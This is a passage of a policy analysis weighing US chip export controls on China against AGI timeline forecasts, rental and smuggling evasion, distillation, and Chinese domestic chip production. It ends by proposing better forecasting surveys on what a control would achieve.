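(Cutting off the parts of the curves that lie before the end of 2026 would raise the 33, 48 and 8 percent by less than two points.)

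The case for a slow rule is therefore strongest under middling timelines. Someone with the shortest forecast thinks AGI will probably arrive before the rule has any effect, so moving the forecast even earlier weakens the case for this particular rule. That person should care a lot about how soon the rule takes effect and very little about how long it lasts. For someone with the middling forecast, starting the rule earlier and ending it later are about equally valuable.

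In practice, the window has no sharp start or end, because chips delivered before the rule binds keep working for years, and a rival denied chips in 2035 may still be short of them in 2037. The figures also assume that the other premises hold. Suppose an official gives a 70 percent chance that computing power decides who is first and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the rule delays China enough to change the result. The middle estimate of 48 percent then falls to about 17 percent (0.48 × 0.7 × 0.5). Halving the official's confidence in the delay would lower the result as much as halving the chance that AGI arrives within the window.

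Some controls take effect much faster. The rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, within days of its release. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gives only about a 1 percent chance of AGI before then. Short timelines are a good argument for rules of this kind, but a poor one for chip-tracking mechanisms that might not become compulsory until 2030 or later under the June text of the Chip Security Act.

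But even a rule that takes effect quickly doesn't remove the chips China already has. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. The sooner AGI comes, the more those stockpiles matter compared with the further sales a ban would block.

### If superintelligence is not close

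A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can also support looser chip controls. In January 2026, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time, and argued for very tight controls if superintelligence is achievable. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) agrees that the answer matters but reaches the opposite conclusion because it finds that progress has plateaued.

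On this view, the strictest controls made sense when a delay of a few years might have let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. Without that prospect, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers take their place, while Chinese companies build capable models anyway.

A plateau in AI progress was a weak basis for the commentary's argument. In February 2026, the commentary described recent gains as modest improvements on selected benchmarks. But by September AI had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, and METR's November estimate suggested faster progress at Anthropic.

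The argument doesn't depend on AI progress reaching a plateau, though. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, but their forecast for AGI was 2047, if it comes this century. An official who trusts them can accept that AI is improving fast and still doubt that a rule lasting until 2036 will be in force when AGI arrives. The last row of the table roughly represents this position.

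The benefit of loosening is also doubtful, since the United States can keep its share of the Chinese market only if China buys American chips. Mint reports that China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to make local companies use domestic ones. If Beijing intends to replace American chips whether or not the rules are loosened, loosening them may bring less benefit than Brookings hopes. It might still let Chinese laboratories get American chips during the years when domestic chips are worst, which is when supporters of controls most want to prevent this.

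### Whether chips are the bottleneck

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the premise about computing power, so its argument depends little on any forecast date. Developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model cheaply by managing memory well and training on synthetic data. Countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, for which smaller models are often enough. Smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce as well. Chatham House concludes that no single point of control will work on its own, and proposes combining limits on the computing power used for training, controls on who can run advanced models and at what scale, and checks on who uses them through the cloud.

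The argument works better against relying on chip export controls alone than against controlling compute, because limiting the computing power used for training would make little sense if computing power no longer mattered. The DeepSeek example is also limited, because American laboratories that learn of an efficient method can use it on far more chips, so the ratio between the two sides stays about the same.

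Supporters of controls start from that ratio. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, called computing power China's main chokepoint in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The figures come from an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations by McGuire, who concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. Feith also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei.

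That is a production gap of 43 to 111 times. The gap in computing power available to AI developers is much smaller, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones.

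The lead in AI itself is even smaller. The institute calculates from past trends that 16 times the computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that China recovers half of this through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that the true lag is about two months longer, because American companies delay releasing their best models.

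Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the gap in computing power would add a little over three months to the American lead. If that is roughly right, ending distillation would add about twice as much to the lead as doubling the gap in chips. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The comparison between distillation and chips is the best evidence for Chatham House's view that chip controls must be combined with other measures, though it also implies that chips matter.

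The AI Futures Project adds that national totals of computing power can be misleading. It once estimated that America had five times China's computing power but that China was only three to six months behind, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Google probably had the most computing power, with about 15 percent of the world's advanced supply, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If Beijing gathered its chips in one project, China could catch up without importing more.

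### How much a control slows China

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* comes closest to measuring the effect of one control. It models how long the November rental rule delays Chinese companies' access to a given level of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced AI systems. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually blocks adds just over a month to the delay by the end of 2028.

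If the effect is proportional, the rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented computing power to produce the six months in the title. The model's largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. Licences and hidden intermediaries could let computing power through. The rule also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users. A broad reading of this exemption could undo much of the rule, because 69 percent of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest data centres at issue comes from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

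The title also overstates what the model shows. The model measures the gap in computing power, in months, and ChinaTalk itself says the gap in what AI models can do is probably narrower.

Early reports from China are consistent with the rule having a real effect. VOA cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot who said that losing all access to overseas computing power could increase the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Another developer, Zhipu, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. But the model was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. Brookings had cited an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5, as proof that Chinese companies could manage entirely on domestic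 chips.

Smugglers evaded the older controls on a large scale. Feith cites an estimate that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Mint reports later figures from the Institute for Progress, which show that nearly a quarter of the supply was rented and a fifth was smuggled. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are having an effect. It does show that chips are scarce in China, but a smuggled chip trains a model as well as a legal one. These figures suggest that enforcing the existing rules could matter as much as writing new ones.

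### How long the effect lasts

Chip controls will probably become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Cold War controls by the United States and its allies delayed their adversaries from getting technology but did not stop them. This is not an objection to chip controls if AGI arrives during the delay, so it matters when the delay would end.

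Mint reports a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That would not necessarily mean the end of the chokepoint, because the domestic share can also rise when foreign suppliers leave. If China got 40 chips from domestic makers and 60 from abroad, cutting the foreign supply to four would raise the domestic share to 91 percent with no increase in domestic production. Chinese production also still has serious problems. The memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of its output of HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022.

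Feith denies that controls drive China towards self-sufficiency, because China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American restrictions. These examples show that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency even without controls, but controls could still speed it up, since Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how policy and Chinese production combine. Under its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, Washington strictly enforces the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures compare computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies:

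| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, tighter controls with fast Chinese production would leave the same fivefold gap as looser controls with slow production. So when the window closes depends about as much on Chinese production as on US controls. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled one between the two scenarios, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

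At the estimated rate of a little over three months per doubling, choosing the tighter scenario would add about two and a half months to the American lead in 2027, and between two and a half and six months in 2030, before accounting for any copying. This conversion is rough because the estimated rate comes from comparing leading laboratories, while Rhodium compares whole countries.

### What a few months are worth

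The value of such a lead depends on what AI does with it. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build better AI. Laboratories already do this in part, but the full version, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible.

If full self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead of two or three months could settle the contest. Rhodium places Anthropic and many China hawks on this side, and says they believe the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power. They also argue that if such AI is dangerous enough for American companies to slow down, those companies can risk doing so only if China slows down as well. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, treats self-improvement as another step in ordinary development. If he is right, a few months' lead would be worth little more than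 a few months' sales, and tighter controls might cost more than that by pushing China towards its own chips.

A survey date for AGI is a poor guide to this dispute because it doesn't indicate whether, or how quickly, the runner-up will catch up with the winner. A forecast of when AI could replace a company's human researchers is more relevant. The AI Futures Project expects this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. If the group is right, the 2027 column matters most and Chinese factories have little time to respond.

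The safety argument for chip controls is weaker if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models. ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown argues that when American laboratories release models later, Chinese laboratories have less to learn from and slow down too. If distillation and similar methods speed up Chinese laboratories by six months, and American companies hold back each model for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. The United States could then regulate its own companies without first imposing the tightest possible chip controls.

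Feith's other reasons for controls don't depend on when advanced AI arrives. He told the senators that AI already guides precise strikes on individual people and helps governments watch their citizens. He also cited a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese army had bought servers from Super Micro, whose co-founder faces charges over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. Supporters who rely on reasons like these still have to show that the control would stop the uses they fear. Picking targets or recognising faces may take far fewer chips than training a leading model, and China would still have plenty of computing power for such uses if it had a twelfth of America's.

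The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) makes the strongest case that chip controls do too much harm. It estimates the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, without a breakdown, and also cites China's restrictions on critical minerals and the lost chance of a common safety regime. Its most serious warning is that a belief that American companies were close to AGI might lead Beijing to act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. An early AGI date that makes a lead more valuable could therefore also raise the risk of war, and a campaigner who cites 2032 in favour of controls has to consider both effects.

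### Asking about the control itself

Some existing forecasts come close to estimating a chip control's effect. Fortune (2025) quotes Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who wrote in March 2025 that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic "even with extremely aggressive export controls". This forecast assumes such controls are in place. Without a matching forecast for looser controls, it doesn't show how much of the lead the stricter ones would provide.

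Public forecasting questions have asked about chip exports and US policy rather than what a control would achieve. Lawrence (2023) posted a Metaculus question about exports of controlled chips to China before 2024, 2026 and 2032, which is close to asking about evasion, but the site annulled it for all three dates. A crowd-forecasting platform asked whether the United States would adopt new or expanded controls on chips, cloud access or AI models in 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd's probability fell from 55 percent in May to 10 percent in December.

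A better survey would follow the biological risk study, which asked the same people for the annual risk with safeguards and without them. For one precisely described chip rule, it would ask:

- By what years does a Chinese developer have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of building the specified AI, with the rule and without it?
- What are the same years for an American developer?
- What share of the restricted computing power would Chinese companies still obtain after one year, and after three?
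- What would the rule cost in lost sales, and how likely is serious retaliation?
- How long a lead would be enough, and for what purpose?

The forecast dates for the United States matter because a control could slow both sides, for example by reducing the revenue that chip companies spend on research. Researchers should calculate the change in the lead for each respondent before taking a median, and tell all respondents to assume that other policies, such as those on distillation, stay the same.

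Whether a rule is worth its cost can depend on how much it is evaded. Suppose a respondent thinks a rule would delay China by 12 months if nobody evaded it and would cost American companies $50 billion. If Chinese companies still obtain 40 percent of the restricted computing power, and the delay shrinks in proportion, the rule delays China by about seven months, at a cost of about $7 billion per month of delay. If they obtain 80 percent, the delay is a little over two months, and each month costs more than $20 billion.

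The hardest question may be how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting this question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead of China, none of whom seemed to have a clear answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raises the similar problem of how to measure the success of export controls. Unless people name a sufficient lead, they can use any result to argue for tighter controls, because they can treat a small lead as dangerous and a large one as proof that the controls work.

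Researchers could score some of the answers soon. Forecasters could estimate the time between Moonshot's next two major releases, or how much computing power Chinese companies will rent abroad at the end of 2027, first assuming that Washington enforces the rental rule strictly and then assuming that it grants most licences. Only the forecasts for the policy Washington follows could be scored. The scores would still show which forecasters understand how Chinese laboratories respond to a chip shortage, and those forecasters' estimates of the delay would deserve more weight than estimates from people who had only been asked for the date of AGI.
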